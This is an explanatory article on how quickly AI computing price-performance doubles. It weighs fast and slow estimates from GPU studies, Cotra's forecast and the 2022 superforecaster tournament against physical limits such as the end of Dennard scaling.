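# Fast and slow doubling times for AI computing power, and the physical limits that bear on them

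## Doubling times, transistors and the quantities forecasters project

Computation has become cheaper since the first electronic computers, and most forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that this will continue. Developers train an AI model by using specialised chips to run an enormous number of arithmetic operations that gradually improve the model. More operations have generally produced more capable models. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2040 therefore often start with how many operations a developer will be able to afford by then, which depends partly on how quickly chip performance per dollar improves.

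If that improvement runs at a constant percentage rate, it can be described by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. Some forecasters expect the computing speed that a dollar buys to double in less than two years, and others expect each doubling to take more than four. Over a few decades, these rates lead to very different amounts of computing speed per dollar. Physics also constrains the forecasts, because the parts of a chip cannot shrink forever and use some energy every time they operate.

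### What a transistor does

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. Current can flow from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain), and the voltage on a third (the gate) turns that flow on or off by lowering or raising an energy barrier in the electrons' path. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, a circuit that computes a very simple function. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Chips that add and multiply numbers are large assemblies of logic gates.

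Digital chips are normally built with CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), which pairs transistors of opposite types. In a CMOS logic gate, one transistor of the pair connects the output to the power supply and the other connects it to ground. They are never both on in the steady state, so almost no current flows while the output stays the same. Each change of output uses energy proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wires and transistors store per volt. In a busy machine a gate is switching only about 1 percent of the time, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the resulting saving over older circuit styles at a factor of more than 30.

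### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, which is what "Moore's law" now usually means. It is an observation about an industry, not a law of physics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the two-year doubling from the 1960s to the 2010s, a period in which chips became millions of times faster and more efficient. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the cost of making a chip hardly depended on how many components it held, so doubling the transistors on a chip roughly halved the cost of each.

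Cheaper transistors alone would not have made computers so much faster. The rest of the explanation comes from a set of rules that Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out for the type of transistor that CMOS uses. Divide every dimension of the transistor by some factor κ, divide the voltages by κ too, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties. The smaller device then behaves like the larger one in miniature. A typical new generation of chips used a κ of about 1.4, with these effects:

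| Property | Multiplied by | Value when κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and insulator thickness | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Area of a transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of chip area | 1 | 1 |

Energy per switch falls steeply because capacitance falls by a factor of κ and the square of the voltage falls by a factor of κ². The last row means that a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter. It could therefore perform about 2.7 times as many switching events per second for the same power and roughly the same money. This is Dennard scaling. While it lasted, forecasters had little reason to distinguish between transistor count, speed and energy efficiency, since all three improved together.

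Dennard and colleagues checked the rules by building transistors at two sizes a factor of five apart. When they rescaled the voltages and currents of the smaller set by five, its measured behaviour closely matched that of the larger set. A transistor that is nominally off still leaks a little current, and they found that the gate voltage needed to stop this leakage is an exception to the rules because it does not shrink with the device.

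The exception eventually ended the scheme. Electrons in a warm material have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over the barrier. The spread depends on temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't narrow it. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold each time designers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on, by 100 millivolts. Thresholds had historically been around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. Halving that to 400 multiplies the leakage by about 10,000. In the early 2000s, at the 130 nm and 90 nm generations of chip manufacturing (called nodes), leakage began to use a noticeable share of a chip's power, and manufacturers nearly stopped lowering voltages.

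With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 cuts the energy per switch by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.7. Doubling the transistors and speeding them up as before would have doubled the chip's power, and chips were already close to the limit of air cooling. At the same power, each generation therefore delivered about 1.4 times the performance of the last, down from 2.7 times. Clock speeds levelled off, and designers began putting several slower processors on a chip in place of one fast one.

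Moore's law continued to hold for transistor density after Dennard scaling ended, but the cost per transistor, which was also supposed to keep falling, levelled off from around 2012, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The sizes in node names kept shrinking, though a name like "3 nm" no longer measures any part of the transistor. AI chips have still kept improving, partly because AI arithmetic splits easily into pieces that many processors can run in parallel, and partly because designers have tailored the chips to that arithmetic. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on computing hardware and AI forecasts, concludes that Moore's law gives forecasters very little information about AI hardware and recommends tracking performance directly. This is sensible, but it leaves open which measure of performance to track.

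### Six quantities that go by the name of "compute"

People in AI use the word "compute" for several things. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does in a second, and the total for a completed training run is measured in FLOP.

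| Quantity | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | FLOP/s | How fast one chip calculates |
| Price-performance | FLOP/s per dollar | How much speed a dollar of hardware buys, after inflation |
| Energy efficiency | FLOP per joule | How many operations a unit of energy pays for |
| Capacity sold | FLOP/s per quarter | The combined speed of all AI chips sold in a period |
| Training compute | FLOP | The total operations used to train one model |
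| Effective compute | FLOP, at a base year's algorithms | Training compute adjusted for better software |

Speed per chip and price-performance can grow at very different rates. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its H100 of 2022. The newer chip cost six times as much and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so it was about a hundred times faster. The spread is wider across the industry. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the training compute of leading language models, 9 months for computing capacity sold, and 1.7 years for price-performance. Applying the five-month figure to price-performance would therefore greatly overstate how fast it improves.

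The fast and slow camps mainly argue about price-performance, which has more than one definition. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only the purchase price, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings, and counts operations on 32-bit numbers. The number of bits, or number format, sets how precisely the chip represents each number. AI often works well with 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. A series that counts each chip's operations in whatever format AI developers currently prefer includes this gain, so it shows faster growth from the same hardware than a series that stays at 32 bits.

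Epoch AI calculates its 1.7-year figure in a third way. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the bits used for each number, then divides the total for all chips sold in a quarter by the total that buyers paid. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits per number therefore shows no improvement. Chips that sell more also count for more in the average, so it can jump when a new generation takes over the market, even if no chip changed that quarter. All of these series use the manufacturer's specified peak speed, which real workloads do not reach.

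### From a budget to a training run

Price-performance matters to an AI forecast because it converts money into operations:

**training compute = spending × price-performance × utilization**

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that the hardware achieves during the run. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, summarised in *Transformative AI and Compute*, assumed a utilization of about one third.

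Price-performance is measured as speed per dollar, so converting it to operations per dollar requires multiplying by the time the hardware runs. Suppose a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and the chips stay useful for four years, or about 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds. At peak speed, each dollar then buys about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A training run that uses $100 million worth of chip lifetime at one-third utilization performs about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (This ignores electricity and networking, which a real budget has to cover.) As long as the useful life of a chip stays the same, it doesn't affect growth rates, so forecasters can usually leave it out.

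Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates do too. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth it measures directly for training compute, although the figures cover somewhat different periods. Utilization rose only about 1.1-fold a year in the small set of models for which Epoch AI had data. Most of the recent growth has come from developers spending more. A forecast that extends the training-compute trend is therefore mostly a forecast about budgets, and the doubling time of price-performance will matter more once budget growth slows.

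Software adds one more multiplier. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same AI performance with fewer operations, which is called algorithmic progress:

**effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress since a base year**

If a 2026 method needs a tenth of the operations that the best 2023 method needed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 counts as 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2023 terms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithmic progress alone doubles effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is faster than any estimate for the hardware, so a projection that includes it will look far more optimistic than one that leaves it out, even when both assume the same chips.

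A single figure for the gain from better algorithms is only an approximation, because the gain can depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with two designs: the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Some of what looks like steady progress in software may therefore be a by-product of larger training runs, and the measured rate depends on which older algorithm is the baseline.

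### Growth rates, doubling times and the years until a limit

Sources report growth either as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, its doubling time in years is

**T = ln 2 / ln g**

where ln is the natural logarithm. For price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year, T = 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years. The reverse conversion is g = 2^(1/T). A doubling time of two years means growth of 41 percent a year, and a doubling time of four years means 19 percent.

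The difference between those percentages compounds into a large gap. Over 26 years, roughly the span from 2024 to 2050, a two-year doubling time gives 13 doublings, which multiply the starting value by 2¹³, or about 8,200. A four-year doubling time gives 6.5 doublings, which multiply it by about 90. The faster projection ends up about 90 times higher, and the slower one would need another 26 years to reach the same level.

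Neither curve takes any notice of physics. To bring in a physical limit, one needs the headroom, which is the factor by which a quantity can still improve before it reaches that limit. Since the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years, it uses up the headroom after

**years until the limit = doubling time × log₂(headroom)**

The base-2 logarithm of the headroom is the number of doublings that remain. Thousandfold headroom allows almost exactly ten doublings, which take 20 years if the doubling time is two years and 40 years if it is four years. An order of magnitude, a factor of ten, is about 3.3 doublings.

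An error in the headroom has a fairly small effect on the predicted date of a limit. If an engineer underestimates the headroom by a factor of two, the limit arrives one doubling time later than predicted, whereas an error of a factor of two in the doubling time doubles or halves the whole wait. People can therefore disagree widely about where a limit lies and still roughly agree about when it will be reached, provided that they agree on the growth rate.

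The formula assumes that growth continues at a constant rate until it reaches the limit and then stops, but real technologies tend to slow down first. Cotra's report, for example, projected that price-performance would double every 2.5 years and level off after improving by six orders of magnitude. That is about 20 doublings, so under the formula growth would end 50 years after the 2020 starting point, in about 2070. Cotra used a curve that flattens gradually and levels off in 2100. The formula is best read as giving the earliest date at which a limit could be reached, unless growth speeds up along the way. The headroom and the doubling time must also describe the same quantity. A limit on how densely transistors can fit on a chip does not directly limit the speed that a dollar buys, because manufacturers can also improve the chip's design or cut its price.

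### Fast and slow scenarios

Below, a fast scenario is one in which price-performance doubles in about two years or less, and a slow scenario is one in which it takes about three years or more. Some serious estimates, including Cotra's 2.5 years, fall between the two. Forecasters often call fast scenarios optimistic and slow ones pessimistic, but these words refer only to the speed of growth. A person who fears advanced AI may well find a slow scenario more comforting.

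The labels "fast" and "slow" are also relative. A doubling time of three years still makes computation ten times cheaper every decade, which would be astonishing in almost any other industry. Even the fast scenario is slow compared with the growth of training compute, which has been doubling about every five months.

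## The case for fast doubling

People who expect fast doubling can point to the chips developers use for AI. In the number formats that matter most for AI, the speed a dollar buys has doubled about every two years since 2007, and somewhat faster since 2023. Over a much longer period, computation also kept getting cheaper while engineers replaced the underlying technology several times.

### Nvidia's datacenter chips since 2007

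Developers train most AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of similar calculations at once. Nvidia has more than 90 percent of the market for the versions that go into datacenters. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, gathered the specifications of 102 of these GPUs, covering 2007 to 2025. They work at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For each property of the chips, such as speed or price, they fitted the curve

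**Y = α × e^(βt)**

where t is the year and the fit determines the constants α and β. The logarithm of this curve is a straight line with slope β, so the doubling time is ln 2 / β. Every GPU has the same weight in the fit, however many Nvidia sold, and all the speeds are theoretical peaks.

Speed per chip grew 62 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, a doubling every 1.43 years, and 51 percent a year in 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling every 1.67 years. Both rates are faster than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. In 64-bit arithmetic, speed doubled every 2.05 years for GPUs with many 64-bit circuits and every 3.79 years for GPUs with few. Memory capacity doubled only every 3.29 years, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the processor, doubled every 3.41 years.

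The differences between number formats largely reflect what Nvidia chose to build. Some scientific programs need 64-bit precision, but AI rarely does, and circuits for one format take up chip area that could be used for another. Nvidia's 64-bit speeds peaked with the H100 in 2022 and have fallen since. AI forecasters therefore have good reason to prefer the 16-bit figure.

These speeds are per chip, though, and the chips' release prices rose 15 percent a year, doubling every 5.03 years. Speed at 16 bits doubles 0.70 times a year and price doubles 0.20 times a year, so speed per dollar doubles 0.50 times a year, or once every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues got the same answer when they fitted speed per dollar directly, finding growth of 41 percent a year. At 32 bits they found 31 percent a year, a doubling every 2.5 years. Their 1.43-year doubling time is for 16-bit speed per chip, so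 quoting it for price-performance greatly overstates the rate of improvement.

Two adjustments would raise the per-dollar rates. The first is for inflation, which the study does not correct for. If general prices rose 2.5 percent a year, the correction would raise 41 percent to about 44 percent and shorten the doubling time to 1.9 years. The second is to count sparsity. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip some multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, which doubles their peak speed. Counting this gives 50 percent a year at 16 bits (doubling in 1.7 years) and 40 percent at 32 bits (2.1 years). Only programs whose data fit this pattern benefit, so the figures without sparsity are safer.

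Even 41 percent may overstate the trend. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. Nvidia then added 16-bit support, followed in 2017 by tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers together in a single step. Together, these changes made 16-bit arithmetic roughly ten times faster. Fitting a straight line to 18 years of data treats that jump as steady growth, and there may not be another such jump in the next 18 years.

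A second worry is that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only about 8 percent a year, doubling every nine years, so programs that move a lot of data will have gained much less than the peak speeds suggest. The price data are also patchy. Nvidia typically publishes no official price for its best datacenter chips, large customers negotiate their own, and the per-dollar fits exclude about a third of the GPUs.

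### Huang's law

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes a much faster trend. The original claim was that GPUs improved 25-fold every five years, doubling about every 1.1 years. By 2024 the claim was a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. That figure is based on the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion operations per second, and the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion.

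Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this trend uses only five GPUs or chip designs and mixes number formats. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, which accounts for a factor of about eight. Number formats can't keep getting shorter, so a trend that includes this change is a poor guide to the future. Their fastest series for all datacenter GPUs, 16-bit speed with sparsity, grows 73 percent a year, compared with 138 percent for Huang's law. The case for fast doubling is stronger without Huang's law, which also leaves out price.

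### What buyers have received since 2023

A fit that treats all chips equally may give a lot of influence to products that few people bought. Epoch AI's series avoids this by weighting chips by spending. It covers 24 kinds of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and measures performance as operations per second multiplied by bits per number. Adjusted for inflation, the average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year (90 percent interval: 36 to 66 percent), which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3 years).

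Growth was very uneven. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024 it was only 6 percent a year, and at that rate doubling would take 12 years. Most of the money in that period went to Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200, and Epoch AI estimates that the price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. When Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, growth jumped to roughly a doubling per year. By the last quarter of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for almost four-fifths of all spending.

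The 1.7-year figure depends a good deal on where the series starts and ends, probably more than its interval implies, because three years of data contain only one big change of generation. The same method would have shown that progress had nearly stopped if used in mid-2024, and that price-performance doubles every year if applied only to the next 18 months.

A longer comparison is somewhat reassuring. In constant dollars, the GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, which Epoch AI calculates as 37 times the performance per dollar. That is 5.2 doublings in nine years, or one every 1.7 years. The match could be luck, since it involves just two chips. Multiplying by bits also doesn't completely cancel the advantage of short formats, because the newest Blackwell GPU is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than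 the expected two.

### Why other estimates come out slower

An earlier estimate from Epoch AI, 37 percent a year or a doubling every 2.2 years, measured something different. Epoch AI took leading datacenter GPUs at their release, without weighting them by sales, and counted an eighth of the cost of a complete eight-GPU server for each one. It also adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, while the newer series uses consumer prices. Including the server slows the measured growth only if the rest of the server has risen in price faster than the GPUs. The difference in period probably matters more, since the newer series covers three years that include the whole switch to Blackwell. The older figure is just above the bottom of the newer one's interval.

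In a 2022 study, Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 gaming and datacenter GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021, and measured their 32-bit speed per dollar. The estimated doubling time was 2.46 years for the whole list (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72), 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that had appeared in well-known machine-learning papers (1.54 to 3.13), and 2.95 years for the 57 GPUs that had the best price-performance in the month of their release (2.54 to 3.52).

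Epoch AI warned against taking 2.07 years as the doubling time for AI. The older machine-learning GPUs in the list offered middling value and the newer ones were among the best, so some of the apparent progress may come from laboratories learning to buy better chips. Epoch AI settled on 2.5 years and thought anything below two or above three was implausible.

One of them later thought that this had given the wrong impression. In a comment on *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the post that announced the study, he wrote that 32-bit speed was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it leaves out tensor cores and shorter formats. He now believed that the true growth was probably faster than Moore's law. That is a fair point against using the 2022 figures for AI, but they still describe ordinary 32-bit arithmetic well. Del Sozzo and colleagues found almost the same per-dollar rate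 at 32 bits using a different set of chips.

The table compares the main estimates. The growth rates for the 2022 study and the doubling times for speed per dollar in the MIT study are converted from the published figures.

| Source | What it measures | Sample and period | Number format | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's law, 2024 version | Speed per chip | 5 Nvidia GPUs, 2016–2024 | 16-bit to 4-bit, with sparsity | 138% | 0.8 |
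| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Speed per chip | 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 62% | 1.43 |
| | Speed per chip | Same | 32-bit | 51% | 1.67 |
| | Speed per chip | Same, in two groups | 64-bit | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 |
| | Memory capacity and bandwidth per chip | Same | None | 23% | 3.29–3.41 |
| | Speed per dollar, before inflation | About two-thirds of the same GPUs | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 |
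| | Speed per dollar, before inflation | Same | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Speed per dollar | 24 kinds of chip, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Speed multiplied by bits | 49% | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, earlier figure | Speed per dollar, including the server | Leading datacenter GPUs | Not specified | 37% | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Speed per dollar | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 |
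| | Speed per dollar | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 |
| | Speed per dollar | 57 best-value GPUs | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 |
| | Speed per dollar | 91 GPUs | 16-bit | 35% | 2.3 |

Much of the apparent disagreement goes away once the rows measure the same thing. In the MIT data, dividing by price adds 0.6 years to the 16-bit doubling time and 0.9 years to the 32-bit one. Going from 16 to 32 bits adds another half a year to the per-dollar figure. The number format alone also made a large difference in an older analysis, Bergal (2019), which gave doubling times of 4.4 years at 32 bits, 3.0 years at 16 bits, and 1.8 years at 16 bits for circuits that multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI thought that analysis used too few data points to be reliable.

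Excluding sparsity, every doubling time in the table for speed per dollar falls between 1.7 and 3 years. The fast end of that range comes from datacenter chips in the formats AI uses, which are the most relevant for forecasting AI. None of these measurements supports a doubling time of a year or less, except over short periods such as the switch to Blackwell.

### The record since 1900

Chip measurements cover less than 20 years and one kind of technology, but a chart that the futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised goes back to 1900. It plots calculations per second per dollar for mechanical calculators, electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, individual transistors and integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, researchers explore alternatives while one technology is still dominant, and the field switches once an alternative becomes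 cheaper and more efficient. Each technology can slow down as it matures without ending the overall trend.

The economist William Nordhaus made one of the best-known estimates of the long-run rate in 2001. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, he found average growth of 55 percent a year since 1940, a doubling every 1.6 years. Growth was below 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80 percent, a doubling every 1.2 years, from 1980 until he wrote. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI forecasting, also found a tenfold improvement about every four years over the quarter-century before 2017, again a doubling every 1.2 years, but with a slower rate in the most recent data.

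The doubling time also depends on the measure used. According to Epoch AI's list of earlier work, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) found a doubling every 1.7 years when they counted simple instructions and every 2.3 years when they counted floating-point operations.

The 1960s and 1970s are the part of this record that best supports the case for fast doubling. Growth was slow for about two decades and then became much faster, so a slow decade is weak evidence that the trend has ended for good.

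The 2023 essay *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that there is no fixed doubling time because growth keeps speeding up. It adds one recent product to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which sold for $270, and draws a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially. On that curve, the doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years and falling. The curve implies about a thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential. The essay argues that published estimates show slower growth because they cover only GPUs, a single technology whose growth flattens as it matures.

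When readers raised several problems with the essay, the writer admitted to fitting the curve by eye but defended acceleration on economic grounds. The writer argued that economic gains compound with technical ones and are probably growing faster than exponentially. The argument depends on this faster-than-exponential growth, because multiplying two steady exponentials gives another steady exponential. An AI researcher who used to design chips pointed out that a hundredfold improvement took six years from 1997, then nine years from 2003, then eleven years to reach the RX 7600. A hundredfold is 6.6 doublings, so progress slowed, with the doubling time rising from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. All three figures are still below two years, so they fit an ordinary fast scenario quite well.

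Data from the years since fit the steeper curve poorly. At 0.93 years per doubling, price-performance should have risen almost eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's average rose 2.5-fold. Although that series tracks what buyers received overall and the essay tracks the best value available, only a very large change in the relationship between the two would explain the gap.

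Charts of this kind also leave out technologies that never became competitive, and show the others only once they had. Picking the cheapest machine in each period is reasonable, since buyers can pick it too, but it makes the chart a poor basis for predicting that another successor will arrive on time. Five technologies give only four changeovers, and we are looking at them because they worked. If the next technology had arrived thirty years late, the industry would not have become the subject of a famous chart.

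Tracking only the cards with the cheapest peak speed can also distort the rate, because the trend can diverge from the price of computation that AI developers can use. The RX 7600, for example, is a gaming card, and cheap gaming cards are hard to use for training large AI models. A commenter on *Trends in GPU price-performance* said the biggest obstacle was their small memory.

When readers of *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* brought up physical limits, the reply was that the chart shows price-performance, and prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster. Nvidia's profits give this argument some support. One commenter went through the company's accounts for the financial year that ended in January 2024. Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion, spent $17 billion on making its products and $9 billion on research, and kept $33 billion as operating profit.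 It could have halved its prices and roughly broken even. Epoch AI's figures also support the argument. Google gets about 2.5 times the performance per dollar from a TPU v6e, at the price it pays its manufacturing partners, that Nvidia's customers get from a GB300.

The market is big enough to attract competitors. Quarterly spending on the chips in that series rose from less than $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion at the end of 2025. But halving prices would double the computing power a given budget buys, and that can happen only once. AMD, which made the RX 7600, had an operating profit of $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue in 2023, so it had almost no room to cut prices. Lower margins could keep a fast trend going for another two or three years, but not for decades.

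### Cotra's forecast of 2.5 years

Ajeya Cotra arrived at the 2.5-year doubling time in her 2020 report by weighing a slow recent trend against a faster long-run one. She put the doubling time from about 2008 to 2018 at three to four years. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) quotes her as saying that this slower trend was probably more informative than older data and fairly likely to reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing.

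The older, faster trend had lasted much longer than the slow one and had continued through more than one change of hardware. She didn't think it made sense to project one slow decade over a period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's A100, new in 2020, improved so much on its predecessor, the V100, that it could fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5. She expected chips to become more specialised for AI as well. This was one of several separate gains that together came to about 144-fold over 20 years, or a doubling every 2.8 years, which is close to the rate she chose.

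*Transformative AI and Compute* points out that Cotra's ceiling allows six orders of magnitude of growth by 2100, half as many as in the previous 60 years. Because her curve flattens, its 20 doublings take 80 years, an average of four years each. Her forecast is therefore moderately fast for the next couple of decades but slow over the century. She based the ceiling on improvements to silicon chips that she could foresee, but wrote that she would bet on price-performance eventually passing it, perhaps by orders of magnitude, through some other technology such as optical computing.

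Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, corrected her hardware numbers in three ways. She had used the V100 as her reference chip for 2020, but the A100, released just after her report, gave two to three times as much performance per dollar. She had used hourly rental prices for chips, but big companies paid two to three times less. She had also assumed that training runs achieved a third of peak speed, a share that had since risen to perhaps half.

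All three corrections make computation cheaper than she had assumed, by a combined factor of 6 to 13. At 2.5 years per doubling, that puts her original curve about six to nine years behind. But the corrections mostly change the starting point. A bulk discount, for example, lowers the price in every later year by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how quickly prices fall. Only the switch to the A100 is evidence about the growth rate, because it partly reflects two years of ordinary progress that her starting figure had missed.

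Even the corrected numbers were too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, estimates of the computation a dollar could buy had passed her 2025 figure by July 2023, along with the lower figure from a group of tournament forecasters. Her growth rate has been more accurate. A doubling every 2.5 years is 32 percent a year, somewhat below both the 37 and the 49 percent that Epoch AI has measured. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged that she had been "pretty close" on hardware prices and had made her big mistake on algorithmic progress.

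That is a better result than Cotra had led readers to expect. Of all the numbers in her report, she considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken". She had not read the semiconductor industry's own technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and she thought a conversation with one could easily change her mind. She trusted the forecast most up to about 2040 and called it "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that.

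## The case for slow doubling

The measured price-performance of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic already takes 2.5 to 3 years to double, so growth has to slow only a little to produce a slow scenario. People who expect a slowdown point out that transistors have stopped getting cheaper, that each improvement takes more research than the last, and that chip factories and memory now cost more. In 2022 a group of experienced forecasters weighed arguments like these, and their answers implied a doubling time of about four years.

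### The superforecasters' price forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records. Participants argued in teams, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its discussion. One question asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The organisers told forecasters to use the processor's retail price at release.

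The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar later converted the answers into operations per dollar to compare them with Cotra's report. They used three questions, on prices, spending and algorithms, each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. The median price forecast for 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Together with the median for 2050, it implies that price-performance doubles every 4.1 years, so a dollar would buy about 80 times as much computation in 2050 as in 2024. At Cotra's 2.5 years per doubling, it would buy about 1,350 times as much. The superforecasters were far from certain, and their range implies doubling times from 2.6 to 7.5 years.

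Part of the disagreement with Cotra is about what to count. She expected a roughly threefold gain from chips that spend less of their cost on moving data, and another factor of two from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The tournament question covered neither gain. If the whole sixfold gain came after 2024, removing it would lengthen her doubling time from 2.5 to 3.3 years, about half the way to 4.1. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, the long-run disagreement is mostly about whether a new technology, such as optical computing, will make computation much cheaper.

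### What the teams argued

The teams' rationales show that their expectations were modest. Even one team's argument for cheaper computation was that price-performance had improved tenfold every ten years, which is a doubling every three years and already a slow scenario. The same team thought growth might return to an older rate of tenfold every four or eight years, but that the slowdown since 2010 might also continue.

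Another team set out what it considered the best argument for high prices. Physical limits in manufacturing would slow Moore's law, limits on how far programs can be run in parallel would stop GPUs from making up the difference, and no new technology would arrive in time. The argument is coherent, but it depends on all three. The second looks the weakest so far, because AI arithmetic still runs very well in parallel. But it would be rash to rule out all three happening over 26 years.

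Several teams worried about events outside the industry. A war over Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made, could raise prices or interrupt progress, and one team thought that moving production to the United States could take decades. An interruption has a limited effect if fast growth resumes afterwards. If progress stops completely for five of the 26 years and otherwise continues at 2.5 years per doubling, the average doubling time rises to 3.1 years, just enough for a slow scenario. If the doubling time is otherwise 1.7 years, the same halt raises the average only to 2.1.

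One team suggested that demand for ever more efficient chips might be weak. That now looks wrong, since quarterly spending on AI chips rose about fifteenfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Another team thought processor speed might level off while memory kept improving. The price of a FLOP would then fall slowly even as computers got better at real work, so a slow doubling time would understate the progress that matters to users.

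### How the forecast has fared

The superforecasters' predictions for the end of 2024 were already too low by July 2023. By then, Epoch AI put the best available GPU at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the superforecasters' median and nearly three times the top of their 90 percent range.

The way the question was posed may explain some of the gap between the superforecasters and Cotra. Cotra estimates that big companies pay a third to a half of the retail price for chips, and the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar think this discount would explain most of the gap. That seems slightly overstated. Cotra's updated figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸, or 5.4 times the superforecasters' figure, so the discount leaves a factor of about 1.8 to 2.7 unexplained.

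Old data probably account for much of the rest. One team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used "faulty data". Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. Using prices 1.5 to 3.5 years out of date would produce about the remaining error of 1.8 to 2.7.

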